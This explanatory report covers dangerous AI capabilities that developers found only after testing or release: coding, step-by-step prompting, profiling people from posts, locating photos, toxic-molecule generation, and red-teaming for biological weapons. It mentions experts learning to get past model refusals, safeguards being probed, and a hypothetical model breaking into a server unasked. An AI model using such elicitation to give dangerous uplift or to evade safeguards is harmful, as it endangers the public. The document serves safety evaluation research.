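# Dangerous AI Capabilities That Developers Discovered Late

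## What does it mean to discover a capability late?

General-purpose AI models, which write text and code and answer questions on almost any subject, learn their skills from examples. Developers don't program in each skill, so they have to test a model to find out what it can do. Some of these skills are dangerous. A model may be able to find software flaws that an attacker could use, or help someone develop a biological weapon. Developers test for such skills but have repeatedly missed some. Invited experts, users, outside researchers and attackers found them instead, or the developer's own staff found them months later.

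The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) is a list of research priorities that grew out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It notes that unexpected capabilities are often discovered only after a system is in use, and that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Whether a discovery counts as late depends on which point in a model's development it is measured from, and there are several to choose from.

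### The life of a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual stages of developing a model. Developers first collect and clean a huge body of text, images and other data. During pre-training, the model learns to predict that data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. During post-training, developers turn the base model into something people can use by training it further on chosen examples and applying reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They usually alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. Throughout, they save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at a given moment.

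A finished model still needs software around it, which can be as simple as a chat window or a content filter. A more complex kind, called a scaffold, gives the model tools, a memory and the chance to work in repeated steps, so that it can carry out a long task.

Before a developer releases a model, its staff may use the model in their own work, a stage known as internal deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that outsiders know little about this stage. The developer then releases the model, either through a paid or free service or by publishing its weights, the numbers set during training. A developer can change or withdraw a service but cannot recall published weights.

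Development continues after release. The developer may keep training the model and connect it to new tools. Users write better prompts and build their own scaffolds, and anyone who has the weights can train the model further.

All this makes it hard to say what counts as one model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as starting with its large pre-training run and including whatever the same company does to it afterwards, before or after release. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, adds that one model may exist in many versions, with different tools and safeguards. This broad definition suits a regulator because a company cannot shed its duties by renaming an update. It is less useful for dating a discovery,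 because a skill found in November's version may not have existed in June's, even if both carried the same name.

### Capability, propensity and elicitation

A capability test is a set of tasks with a rule for deciding whether the model has succeeded at each. In a typical hacking task, the tester sets up a practice computer system with a known weakness and hides a string of characters inside it. The model passes if it retrieves the string. Its score on the test is the share of tasks it passes.

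Test designers have borrowed a formula from educational testing to get from scores to the underlying ability:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. The chance of success always increases with ability, and it is one half when ability equals difficulty.

A capability is something a model can do when someone makes a competent attempt to get it to do it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a similar definition from philosophy, in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The paper also separates competence (having the skill) from performance (showing it). For dangerous skills, "reliably" probably sets the bar too high, because an attacker who fails nineteen times can often try again.

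Propensity, unlike capability, is what a model tends to do unasked, and the formula above does not fit it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) shows why with the example of a model offered a sure $10, an even chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average, at $15, against $10 and $5. An overly cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500, so success requires a propensity between a lower and an upper limit. The paper therefore multiplies two curves of the kind above, one rising and one falling. In its experiments, capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did alone.

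The distinction between capability and propensity matters whenever a model refuses a request. A model that refuses to write an attack program does so because post-training taught it to, and it may still be able to write one. A tester who counts refusals as failures is therefore measuring propensity but reporting it as capability. If a model breaks into a system unasked, the incident is evidence of both the capability and the propensity.

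Elicitation means drawing a capability out of a model. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the main techniques: prompts that encourage the model to plan or to break a task into parts, tools such as a command line or internet access, picking the best of several answers, scaffolds, and setups in which several copies of a model criticise one another. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, can serve the same purpose. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training computation would have. The elicitation gap is the difference between the skill measured in a test and the skill the same model shows with better elicitation.

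Small shortcomings in a test can add up. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) work through a simplified case in which nine features of a test setup each preserve 95% of a model's performance. Multiplied together, they leave 63%. Real features interact and can make up for one another, so the figure is only an illustration, and their broader point does not depend on it. They argue that a capability claim that omits how the tester elicited the skill is a claim about one test configuration. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which compares three scaffolds across five models on a test for AI assistants, likewise criticizes published scores for mixing what the model can do with what the scaffold lets it do.

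A model that shows a skill in testing has that skill, but *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) points out that a failure does not prove the skill is absent, because another prompt might have worked. A low score on a dangerous skill is therefore best read as a lower bound on what the model can do. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that test results also often seem to overstate how useful a model is in practice, since real work is messier than a test. For example, a high score on breaking into practice systems does not show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

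### Four dates

Any case of late discovery involves four dates.

| Date | What happens | What can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Presence date | The model first has the skill | Tests on saved checkpoints, and then usually only a range |
| Test date | Someone first tests the model for the skill | A test report, if it gives the date of the test |
| Knowledge date | The developer learns that the model has the skill | A dated report, warning or statement |
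| Access date | Other people can first use the skill or feel its effects | The start of internal deployment, an outside trial or release |

Discovery lag is the time from the presence date to the knowledge date. Exposure time is the time from the access date to the knowledge date, and it is zero if the developer knew before anyone else had access. The test date isn't used to calculate either one, but it shows whether the developer had looked for the capability.

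The access date can fall well before release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, argues that a model can do harm while it is still inside the company, through theft, misuse by staff or its own actions. Exposure should therefore start with internal use wherever that date is public. It ends once the developer knows of the capability, even if the danger continues, because a company that then leaves the model on sale is doing so knowingly, whether or not the decision is a good one.

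The presence date is the hardest to establish, though researchers can get close to it under good conditions. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) used Pythia, a family of open language models with 154 available checkpoints, or copies saved during training. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. If the finished model could do it, the researchers tested the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half must contain the change, and so on. This takes about eight tests instead of 154, provided that a skill, once acquired, stays. They then took the midpoint between the last checkpoint without the skill and the first one with it, but this is still an estimate, because the skill could have appeared anywhere between the two. The estimate also doesn't apply to other models, because the same skill appeared at different points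 in training runs that differed only in their random starting values.

The answer also depends on how hard the tester tries. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) tested an image generator on combinations outside its training examples, such as a small blue object. With ordinary prompts, the early checkpoints seemed unable to produce it. Exaggerating the prompt, or adjusting the model's internal representation directly, produced the right image consistently from about 6,000 training steps, much earlier than ordinary prompts did. This was a toy system, and the size of the delay may not carry over to large language models, but the result shows that a checkpoint can fail a test and still have the skill.

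The earliest version in which someone has demonstrated the skill sets a firm latest date for when it appeared, but the last version in which a serious attempt failed sets only a tentative earliest date. Outsiders who have access only to the released model can usually establish only that the skill was present by release, so any discovery lag they calculate is a minimum.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer finishes pre-training a model on 1 April and saves the base model. Post-training ends on 20 May, and staff start using the model in their own work on 25 May. On 1 June the safety team gives the model 100 hacking tasks, with few tools and one attempt at each. The model solves 5. The developer publishes that score and releases the model on 15 June. On 1 November outside researchers report that the model, with its weights unchanged, solves 75 of the same tasks in a scaffold that lets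 it run commands, keep notes and try again.

The elicitation gap is 70 percentage points. Tools and notes would probably have to account for much of it, because a model is likely to solve the same few easy tasks on each attempt and keep failing the hard ones. Retries alone could in principle produce the whole gap if the model had an independent 5% chance at every task on every attempt, since 27 attempts would then solve about 75% of the tasks (1 − 0.95^27 ≈ 0.75).

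The developer now runs the new scaffold on its saved copies of the model. The copy from 20 May solves 74 tasks and the base model from 1 April solves 30. If solving half the tasks counts as having the skill, the model acquired it between those two dates. The discovery lag is at least 165 days and may be 214, or longer if the base model would have done better with other prompts. Exposure lasted 160 days counting from internal use, or 139 counting from release.

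This assumes that a competent team could have built the scaffold in June. If the scaffold instead depends on a tool that did not exist until 1 October, nobody, including attackers, could have drawn out the skill before that day. The lag and the exposure then both shrink to 31 days, even though the two scores are the same.

When a better tool reveals a skill in a model whose weights haven't changed, one could argue that the model had the skill from the start. That argument has some force when a company is deciding whether to publish weights, since it can't take them back when a better tool arrives. But it seems fairer to judge a test by what a competent tester could have done at the time.

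### Four kinds of lateness

The simplest reason for discovering a capability late is that the developer didn't test for it. If the safety team in the example had tested only for biology, it would have had no hacking score, and the outside researchers would have been the first to test the skill. A developer can test only for dangers that someone has thought of, so even careful companies will discover some capabilities late for this reason.

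In the first version of the example, the developer tested for the skill, but the test underestimated it. This can be worse than no result, because a score of 5% looks like evidence of safety and can help justify a release.

The version with the October tool belongs to a third kind of case, in which new tools or prompts add a skill after training. More thorough testing in June would not have found the skill. The developer could have found it only by testing again once the tool appeared, so the mistake, if there was one, was not retesting.

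Finally, a developer may see signs of a capability without understanding them. For example, an engineer at the same company might see logs in July of the model breaking into a practice server and file them as a software fault. If the company doesn't understand the logs until November, the knowledge date is November, and July is recorded separately as the date of the first sign. Such cases should be judged cautiously, because a log that looked like one fault among thousands can seem obvious in hindsight.

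Real cases often mix these. A weak test may produce a low score along with a few odd successes that nobody follows up.

### What counts as evidence

A case qualifies as a documented late discovery only if a dated document shows what the developer knew and when. The document may be a system card (the report a developer publishes about a new model), an incident report, or an outside researcher's warning together with the developer's reply. A user's story about a chatbot's behavior, however plausible, is not enough if nothing shows when the developer heard of it.

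Even academic papers often omit when an evaluation took place. Of the papers Gringras and Salahshoor audited and could read in full, only 18.4% included this information. If a paper gives only its publication date, the test happened on or before that day, possibly long before. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* allows for similar uncertainty in reports of serious incidents by asking for start and end dates or the best approximation.

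Uncertainty about when a model gained a skill tends to make the discovery lag look too short, because the skill may be older than its first demonstration. Late publication makes the lag look too long, because the developer may have known about the skill for weeks before publishing. The rule also picks up more cases from developers that publish dated test results and admit their mistakes than from those that publish nothing, so a count of cases by company is weak evidence of which company tests best.

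## Which skills did users and outside researchers find after release?

GPT-3 is a well-known early case. OpenAI announced the language model in May 2020 and opened it to some outside users through a trial service in June. Outsiders have since found skills in other models, such as hacking and virology, that matter more for safety. But GPT-3 has a long public record, and its case shows how hard it can be to tell who discovered what.

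### GPT-3 and computer code

After OpenAI released GPT-3, it learned from a user's tweet that the model could build websites in JavaScript, according to Dario Amodei, a former vice president of research at OpenAI who co-founded Anthropic. During training, the company had been surprised to find that GPT-3 could speak Italian and write Python code. Amodei described these discoveries at a conference in February 2023 (De Vynck, Lerman and Tiku, 2023, *Microsoft's AI chatbot is going off the rails*, Washington Post). He said that a developer has to give a model to a million people before discovering some of what it can do, and worried that a company could build a model that was very good at cyberattacks without knowing it.

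The article doesn't name the user. It was most likely Sharif Shameem, co-founder of Debuild. On 17 July 2020 Shameem tweeted that he had built a working app in React, a JavaScript toolkit, by describing it to GPT-3. A post on a programmers' forum, *If any of you are on Twitter and following the tech trends*, preserves the tweet, and the poster wrote that the demonstration was "both amazing and freaking me out". Business Insider described another of Shameem's demonstrations, in which the typed request was for the Google logo, a search box and two light grey buttons. The writer Gwern, who experimented with GPT-3 at length that summer, reported that code of this sort often worked or needed only minor fixes.

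If this was the tweet Amodei meant, OpenAI learned of the skill about a month after outsiders first had access. However, the company already knew that GPT-3 could write some code. Gwern notes that OpenAI's launch page for the service included code completion among its examples. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) reports that OpenAI's early investigation of GPT-3 had shown it could write simple Python programs from short descriptions, although nobody had explicitly trained it to. The tweet added another programming language and a more impressive use. The story also rests on a recollection from more than two years later, so it is better evidence that OpenAI was surprised than of exactly when the surprise came.

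The work of Chen and colleagues led to Codex, a version of GPT trained further on public code, and to GitHub Copilot, a product that suggests code to programmers. The team collected the training data for Codex in May 2020, two months before Shameem posted his tweet, which suggests that Codex was not OpenAI's response to it.

To measure Codex, the team wrote 164 programming problems, called HumanEval, and ran each answer against about eight tests on average. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems at the first attempt and GPT-3 solved none. GPT-3's score is compatible with the websites because the two kinds of evidence measured different things. Shameem chose which results to show, and a page with a few buttons follows patterns common on the web, whereas HumanEval asked for short, self-contained functions that had to pass every test. A safety team looking only at the HumanEval score would probably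 have concluded that GPT-3 couldn't program at all.

The number of attempts mattered too. The researchers drew n answers to each problem, counted the c correct ones, and estimated the chance that a random selection of k answers would contain at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If one answer in 200 is correct, the problem scores 0.5% with one attempt and 50% with 100. Codex's overall score rose from 28.8% with one attempt to 70.2% with 100. The higher score assumes that someone can recognise the correct answer. For a version of Codex with additional training, at least one of 100 answers was right on 77.5% of problems, but choosing the answer to which the model gave the highest average probability solved only 44.5%. A user with an automatic way of checking answers can therefore solve many more problems with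 the same model than a user without one.

By 2026 it is common knowledge that general-purpose models can program. Developers train for the skill, sell it and report scores for it when they release a model.

### Step-by-step prompting

GPT-3 was bad at arithmetic when it came out, as OpenAI reported in its paper on the model. It usually got multiplication problems wrong when asked just for the answer, but did much better when asked to work through the same problems in steps.

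In July 2020, people using OpenAI's trial service and AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, found that they could get the model to work through problems by setting up a fictional conversation in which a character explained the solution one step at a time, according to Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue*. Some of them were anonymous gamers on the forum 4chan, according to Lara Translate's *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, a summary of an article in The Atlantic. Accounts often place this discovery long after GPT-3's development. Matuschak's *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* does so, citing a 2023 paper by Samuel Bowman. The later date is correct for the academic literature, which took up the method in earnest in 2022.

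The same summary names Zach Robertson as another early discoverer. *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, a post by Robertson, describes getting GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by splitting the job between two running copies. One copy picked out the first number and the other kept a running total. This worked for small sums, with some retries, but struggled with large ones. A reader who tried a similar prompt got a useless reply recommending a ready-made function. Robertson answered that the reader had given up too quickly, since one could respond to the model and teach it. Informal discoveries typically look like this at first, with a patient user getting a result that the next person doesn't, and it isn't obvious which of them has learned something about the model.

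Gwern offers a simple explanation of why writing out steps helps. If a problem has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, it solves the whole problem with probability pⁿ. At 90% per step, it solves a five-step problem 59% of the time, and at 99% it solves it 95% of the time. Making each step easier can therefore make the final answer much more likely to be right. Gwern also speculates that the written steps serve as working memory. Without them, a model like GPT-3 has to produce its answer immediately, which it does by default because most human writing leaves out the intermediate steps.

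*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, January 2022) measured the effect of the trick. The researchers put a few solved problems, with the reasoning written out, in front of each new question. With eight such examples, Google's PaLM model scored 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 17.9% when the examples left out the reasoning. The higher score was the best then known, and it beat that of a version of GPT-3 that had extra training for the task and a second model to check its answers.

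In May 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues left the examples out of the prompt in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step", let the model write out its reasoning, and then used a second prompt to extract the final answer. The score on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, rose from 17.7% to 78.7%.

People often attribute this result to GPT-3, but the model was text-davinci-002, a later relative that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, using data that ran to June 2021. Kojima and colleagues also tested the original GPT-3, and the difference is large:

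| Model | Question alone | With the added sentence | With eight worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 3.3% | 19.0% | 44.3% |
| text-davinci-001 | 8.0% | 47.8% | 36.8% |
| text-davinci-002 | 17.7% | 78.7% | 93.0% |

The 2020 model did have a hidden skill, but a weaker one than the famous figure suggests. The sentence raised its score to 19%, and it needed worked examples to reach 44%. Later training presumably accounts for most of the remaining difference between it and text-davinci-002. The sentence made almost no difference in the smaller versions of GPT-3, so a developer who had tried it only on a small model would have concluded that it didn't work.

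The wording also mattered. Kojima and colleagues tried sixteen sentences on text-davinci-002. "Let's think" alone gave a score of 57.5%, while "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%, hardly better than adding no sentence. Later that year, *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) used a program to search for better wording and found a longer sentence that raised the score to 82.0%. On one set of common-sense questions, however, step-by-step prompting lowered the score from 68.8% to 64.6%, partly because the model sometimes chose several answers when the question allowed only one.

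OpenAI had tested arithmetic, but its test underestimated the skill. Getting the better result required no new tool, only a different way of asking, and hobbyists found one within weeks of getting access. There is no public date for when OpenAI's staff understood this, but enthusiasts discussed the trick widely in 2020, so someone at the company may well have known long before the papers came out.

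The same sentence also improved results on symbol puzzles and on tracking objects as they changed places. Better arithmetic isn't dangerous in itself, but a tester who didn't know about the sentence could have underestimated many skills at once, including dangerous ones.

Developers now train "reasoning models" to work through a problem step by step before answering, so users no longer have to ask for this in the prompt. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that one such model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. A tester needs to know only that this "reasoning" works, though the essay also says that scientists still disagree about what it is.

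### Personal details from ordinary posts

The harm is more direct in the case of privacy. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues studied how much a language model could infer about a person from what they had written about other subjects. In one example, a commenter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". The commenter doesn't name a city, but GPT-4 worked out that it was Melbourne, since the manoeuvre is characteristic of that city.

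The researchers collected comments from 520 public Reddit profiles. Human annotators recorded eight attributes where they could: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. The annotators could use a search engine and see which forums the comments came from, while the models had to guess the same attributes from the text alone. GPT-4 did best, with a correct first guess about 85% of the time and a correct answer among its top three guesses about 95% of the time. The researchers estimated that the models did the work at about a hundredth of the cost of human annotators and 240 times as fast. Running the comments through a commercial tool that removes personal information didn't solve the problem, because the clues were often in turns of phrase that such tools don't remove.

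The 85% figure covers only attributes that the annotators had been able to work out, so it is not the chance that GPT-4 can learn any given fact about any given person. The "right" answers were also the annotators' judgements, which the people who wrote the comments had not confirmed. The test does show that GPT-4 comes close to a careful human investigator on profiles that give something away. The low cost is probably more worrying than the accuracy. A stalker could always have spent an afternoon reading one person's comments, but nobody had the time or money to do that for everyone on a forum.

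OpenAI had partly anticipated this risk. In the GPT-4 system card, published with the model in March 2023, it warned that GPT-4 could combine different kinds of information and that someone might use it with outside data to try to identify individuals. In one example, GPT-4 matched a phone number to an email address at Rutgers University, using the number's New Jersey area code as the clue. But the card didn't include a measurement of how accurately GPT-4 could profile a stranger from ordinary writing. Staab and colleagues published one seven months later, after sharing their data with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

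Models have become much more capable and cheaper to run since 2023, so these figures probably understate what someone could do with a leading model in 2026.

### Locating photographs

OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model that could examine images, on 16 April 2025. Within a day or so, people were posting examples of it working out where a photo was taken, often from a street scene or a restaurant menu. The model could crop and enlarge parts of a picture as it reasoned and search the web for what it saw. TechCrunch reported on the trend on 17 April and pointed out that someone could take a picture from a stranger's social media account and ask where the person was.

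Casual demonstrations like these can mislead, because a photo file may contain coordinates and ChatGPT may have access to the user's approximate location. The programmer Simon Willison ran into the second problem after publishing an enthusiastic account of o3 locating a photo taken near Willison's home. Scott Alexander, a writer who tested the model in May 2025, chose five deliberately difficult pictures and used screenshots to remove the hidden data. The model identified a nearly featureless plain as part of the high plains of Texas and New Mexico, and placed a picture of rocks in Nepal within a few kilometres. It failed to locate a student's room. Five pictures are too few to establish a success rate, but the two successes are unlikely to be lucky guesses.

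OpenAI had known about this kind of risk for at least a year and a half. Its September 2023 system card for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, describes tests of whether the model could name the city in a photograph. OpenAI warned in the card that this skill could reveal the location of people who wanted to keep it private. It added that the model usually couldn't place a photograph more precisely than the city, which made it less likely that someone could find a person's exact location with the model alone.

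By 2025 that reassurance was out of date. TechCrunch found no discussion of the issue in OpenAI's safety report on o3, and few signs of safeguards against it. OpenAI replied that it had trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information, and that identifying locations could be beneficial, for example in emergency response. The reply suggests that OpenAI knew o3 could identify locations, but not that it had measured how precisely o3 could do so. TechCrunch also found that GPT-4o, OpenAI's model from the previous year, often gave the same correct answer as o3, and faster. Some of what amazed people in April 2025 had therefore been available for months before a new model and a wave of posts led them to try it.

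In this case, a published risk assessment described one model and became outdated as later models improved. Nobody has shown that OpenAI was unaware of what o3 could do, so this isn't a clear case of late discovery. The skill combines image recognition, reasoning and web search, which are ordinary features of leading models in 2026.

### The Bengali claim

Some reports of surprising skills turn out to be wrong. On 16 April 2023 the American television programme *60 Minutes* reported that a Google AI model had adapted on its own to Bengali, a language it "was not trained to know". James Manyika, a senior Google executive, said on the programme that after a little prompting in Bengali, the model could translate all of the language. Many viewers concluded that the model had taught itself Bengali.

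Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, replied on Twitter that Bengali was in the training data. Google's own 2022 paper on PaLM had reported that Bengali made up 0.026% of the training text. Because PaLM trained on 780 billion tokens, or pieces of words, even this small share came to about 200 million tokens.

Google then told BuzzFeed News that the model had been trained to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but not specifically to translate or answer questions. The programme was therefore wrong about where the model's knowledge of Bengali came from. Google's narrower claim is reasonable, and is much like the claim about GPT-3 and Python. A model that learns to predict text in two languages can learn to translate between them without specific training, and this may well surprise its developer.

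The same check is worth making on GPT-3's Italian, since about 7% of the model's training text was not in English. A tiny share of a huge dataset can be enough to teach a skill, so a developer can't rule out a skill just because it collected hardly any material on the subject. Bengali is now a routine skill, and Google offers its Gemini chatbot in the language.

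## What did specialists find in chemistry and biology?

Checking a model's advice on a virology experiment takes a virologist, unlike checking whether a website works or a guess about a photograph is right. Specialists therefore made most of the discoveries in chemistry and biology, often because a developer or conference organiser had asked them to look.

### Forty thousand toxic molecules

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals is a small company in North Carolina that searches for new drugs. Its MegaSyn software proposes molecules, and separate models predict how each would act in the body. Normally a molecule gains points for acting on the intended target and loses points for being toxic. In 2021 the company prepared a talk for a conference organised by Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The organisers wanted to know how someone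 could misuse drug-discovery AI. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* that the thought "had never previously struck us".

For the talk, the company changed the scoring to reward toxicity. In less than six hours, the software proposed 40,000 molecules that met the chosen threshold. They included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons, none of which were in the training data. Many others were new, and the company's models predicted they would be more toxic than known agents.

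The date of the discovery is unusually clear because Collaborations Pharmaceuticals (2024) has published the email in which its chief executive, Sean Ekins, suggested the idea to a colleague on 27 August 2021, about two weeks before the conference. The company had built MegaSyn earlier, so the software could presumably have done this for some time, but the company hadn't noticed because it had never checked.

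The headline number rests on predicted toxicity, because nobody made or tested any of the molecules. The predictions came from a model that had learned mainly from drugs, pesticides and environmental toxins, and they are less reliable because the new molecules were quite unlike those. Finding VX and its relatives does show that the search reached dangerous compounds. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, sensibly treats the study as evidence of how easily someone can redirect a drug-design tool, not as evidence that the particular molecules are toxic.

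An attacker would still have to make the substance and turn it into a weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, noted in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that past weapons programmes had repeatedly failed to do in practice what seemed possible in theory. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University replied, in effect, that getting candidates quickly could still speed up the work. Both points seem right, and the study can't show how much time an attacker would save.

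Publishing the result was also risky, so Urbina and colleagues removed details before submitting the paper, and the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more. The paper came out in March 2022, and the White House asked for a briefing that month. Ekins has since questioned whether the work should have gone ahead.

### GPT-4 before and after it had tools

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts the same month. More than 50 took part before the release in March 2023, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. Each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model, as Murgia (2023) reported in *OpenAI's red team*, a Financial Times article based on interviews with more than a dozen of them. They used early versions with few safeguards, so they could see what the model could do as well as what it would refuse.

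Some of the experts asked GPT-4 and ordinary search engines the same weapons-related questions. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. OpenAI concluded that the information would be most useful to people without scientific training. But many of GPT-4's answers were vague, impractical or wrong, and long answers were more likely to contain errors. People without that training are also more easily misled by such errors because they are less able to check the answers.

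GPT-4 could do more in chemistry when it was connected to other tools. Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, gave it access to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. White told Murgia that the model had suggested a new nerve agent and, with these tools, had even found a place to make the agent. OpenAI's card describes a similar experiment in which GPT-4 started from a leukaemia drug and found alternatives that a customer could buy. The company warned that the same method could work for dangerous compounds.

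The two accounts don't quite agree, because OpenAI also wrote that its testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. OpenAI may have meant GPT-4 without tools, or it may not have counted an untested suggestion as engineering. Neither account gives evidence that White's compound would have worked.

Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, another tester, was less worried. She spent about ten hours with the model and said in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do…* (Gaulkin, 2023), "I didn't think it was that scary." However, ten hours is a short time to look for a rare but serious failure, and her work focused on military security rather than chemistry. Yong-Bee Lim, a biosecurity specialist who read the system card, noted that GPT-4 did not seem to provide the scientific steps that come after obtaining materials.

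OpenAI learned of these skills at most seven months after training ended and before the public had access, which is good by the standard of most cases in this field. The tools were the weak point, because the company was about to let ChatGPT users connect the model to outside services through plug-ins, and a test of the model alone would have missed what White found. OpenAI told Murgia that it had tested the plug-ins before launching them. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and developers routinely give current models search and other tools.

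### Anthropic's 150 hours

Anthropic ran a similar exercise on biological weapons over the first six months of 2023. The company and leading biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours testing its model. The experts used a version without the monitoring that Anthropic applied to its public service, and they learned to get past the model's refusals.

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) gives the conclusions but withholds the details as too sensitive. The model sometimes produced accurate, detailed, expert-level information. This was rare in most of the areas the experts tried, but not in all, and larger models did better. Anthropic judged that a model without safeguards could help a malicious user more than the internet alone. It thought the effect was probably small but growing quickly, and that the danger could become real within two or three years rather than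 five or more.

In response to the exercise, Anthropic adjusted its training so that the model could better distinguish harmful from harmless uses of biology, added filters to its public model, and began building a permanent team for such tests. It also wanted to measure how much faster people could work towards harm with a model than with a search engine. Expert impressions can't measure this, because an expert who already knows the answer can only guess how much the model would help someone who doesn't.

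The post doesn't date the individual findings, so readers can't calculate how long the public model went without the new filters. They also can't check the forecast against the evidence behind it. The forecast was still a reasonable guide to Anthropic's own decisions, as the company applied much stronger safeguards 22 months later.

### A test that experts mostly fail

In April 2025, researchers at the nonprofits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which provided a score that outsiders could examine. TIME reported that they had consulted virologists to create very difficult questions about what to do when a laboratory procedure goes wrong. This kind of knowledge usually comes from experience and is hard to find in textbooks.

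*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of the test with 279 questions, 172 of which include images. This version leaves out explicitly hazardous material. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) classifies the questions as "multi-select", meaning that more than one of the listed statements can be correct. Guessing is therefore much less likely to succeed than on an ordinary multiple-choice test. If a question listed five statements and credited only the exact combination, a random guess would have a 1 in 32 chance of being right.

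Virologists with internet access correctly answered an average of 22.1% of the questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that o3 did better than 94% of the experts when compared with each one on the questions that expert had answered.

These results are striking, but the expert average was low because the questions were so specialised that most virologists failed most of them. A model that beats a virologist on such questions may still be unable to do much of a virologist's daily work. *Beam Model Technical Report* likewise treats VCT as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out a biological attack.

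The researchers published only days after OpenAI released o3, but earlier models already had the skill. SecureBio wrote in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that its team had not expected to find that models "had already begun to surpass experts a year ago". People could therefore use a model with this skill from about spring 2024, but the public didn't learn of it until spring 2025. Developers may have known sooner from private tests, so a year is the delay before public measurement and not necessarily the time any company took to discover the skill.

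Running a new test on old models is a good way to uncover such delays. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran eight biology tests ten times each on 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. On the VCT questions without images, the best score rose more than fourfold over the period, and o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists. Researchers could have made the same comparison much earlier if someone had written the questions.

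### Safeguards without proof

Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* describes small trials that the company reported in March 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its leading model. The model gave novices some help with tasks related to biological weapons, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have caused it to fail.

Two months later, when the company had to decide how to release Claude Opus 4, it ran another trial, which Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the necessary steps. Uplift is the difference the model makes, measured as either the gap between the two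 groups' average scores or the ratio of one to the other.

Such a trial tests the risk more directly than an exam does, because it measures what people do with the model. But it is small enough for one person to shift the results. A participant who scores 50 points above the rest raises the average by five points in a group of ten, and by about six in a group of eight. The participants also only wrote plans, so the trial couldn't show whether any of them could have done the practical work.

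The trial was one of several tests, which also included expert red-teaming and virology questions. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) describes the biological tests. From the combined results, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 could give dangerous help, so it released the model under its "ASL-3" safeguards, which are stricter protections that it had not applied to any earlier model. It did this without proof that the model was dangerous, because using the weaker safeguards would have required convincing evidence of safety, which the company no longer had.

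OpenAI made a comparable decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* quotes Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, calling it "the first model we've classified as High capability in biology & chemistry". OpenAI switched on its strongest safeguards for it. OpenAI later disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had been trying to get past the company's biological safeguards since May, including those on ChatGPT agent. That work tests the safeguards rather than the model's biological capabilities.

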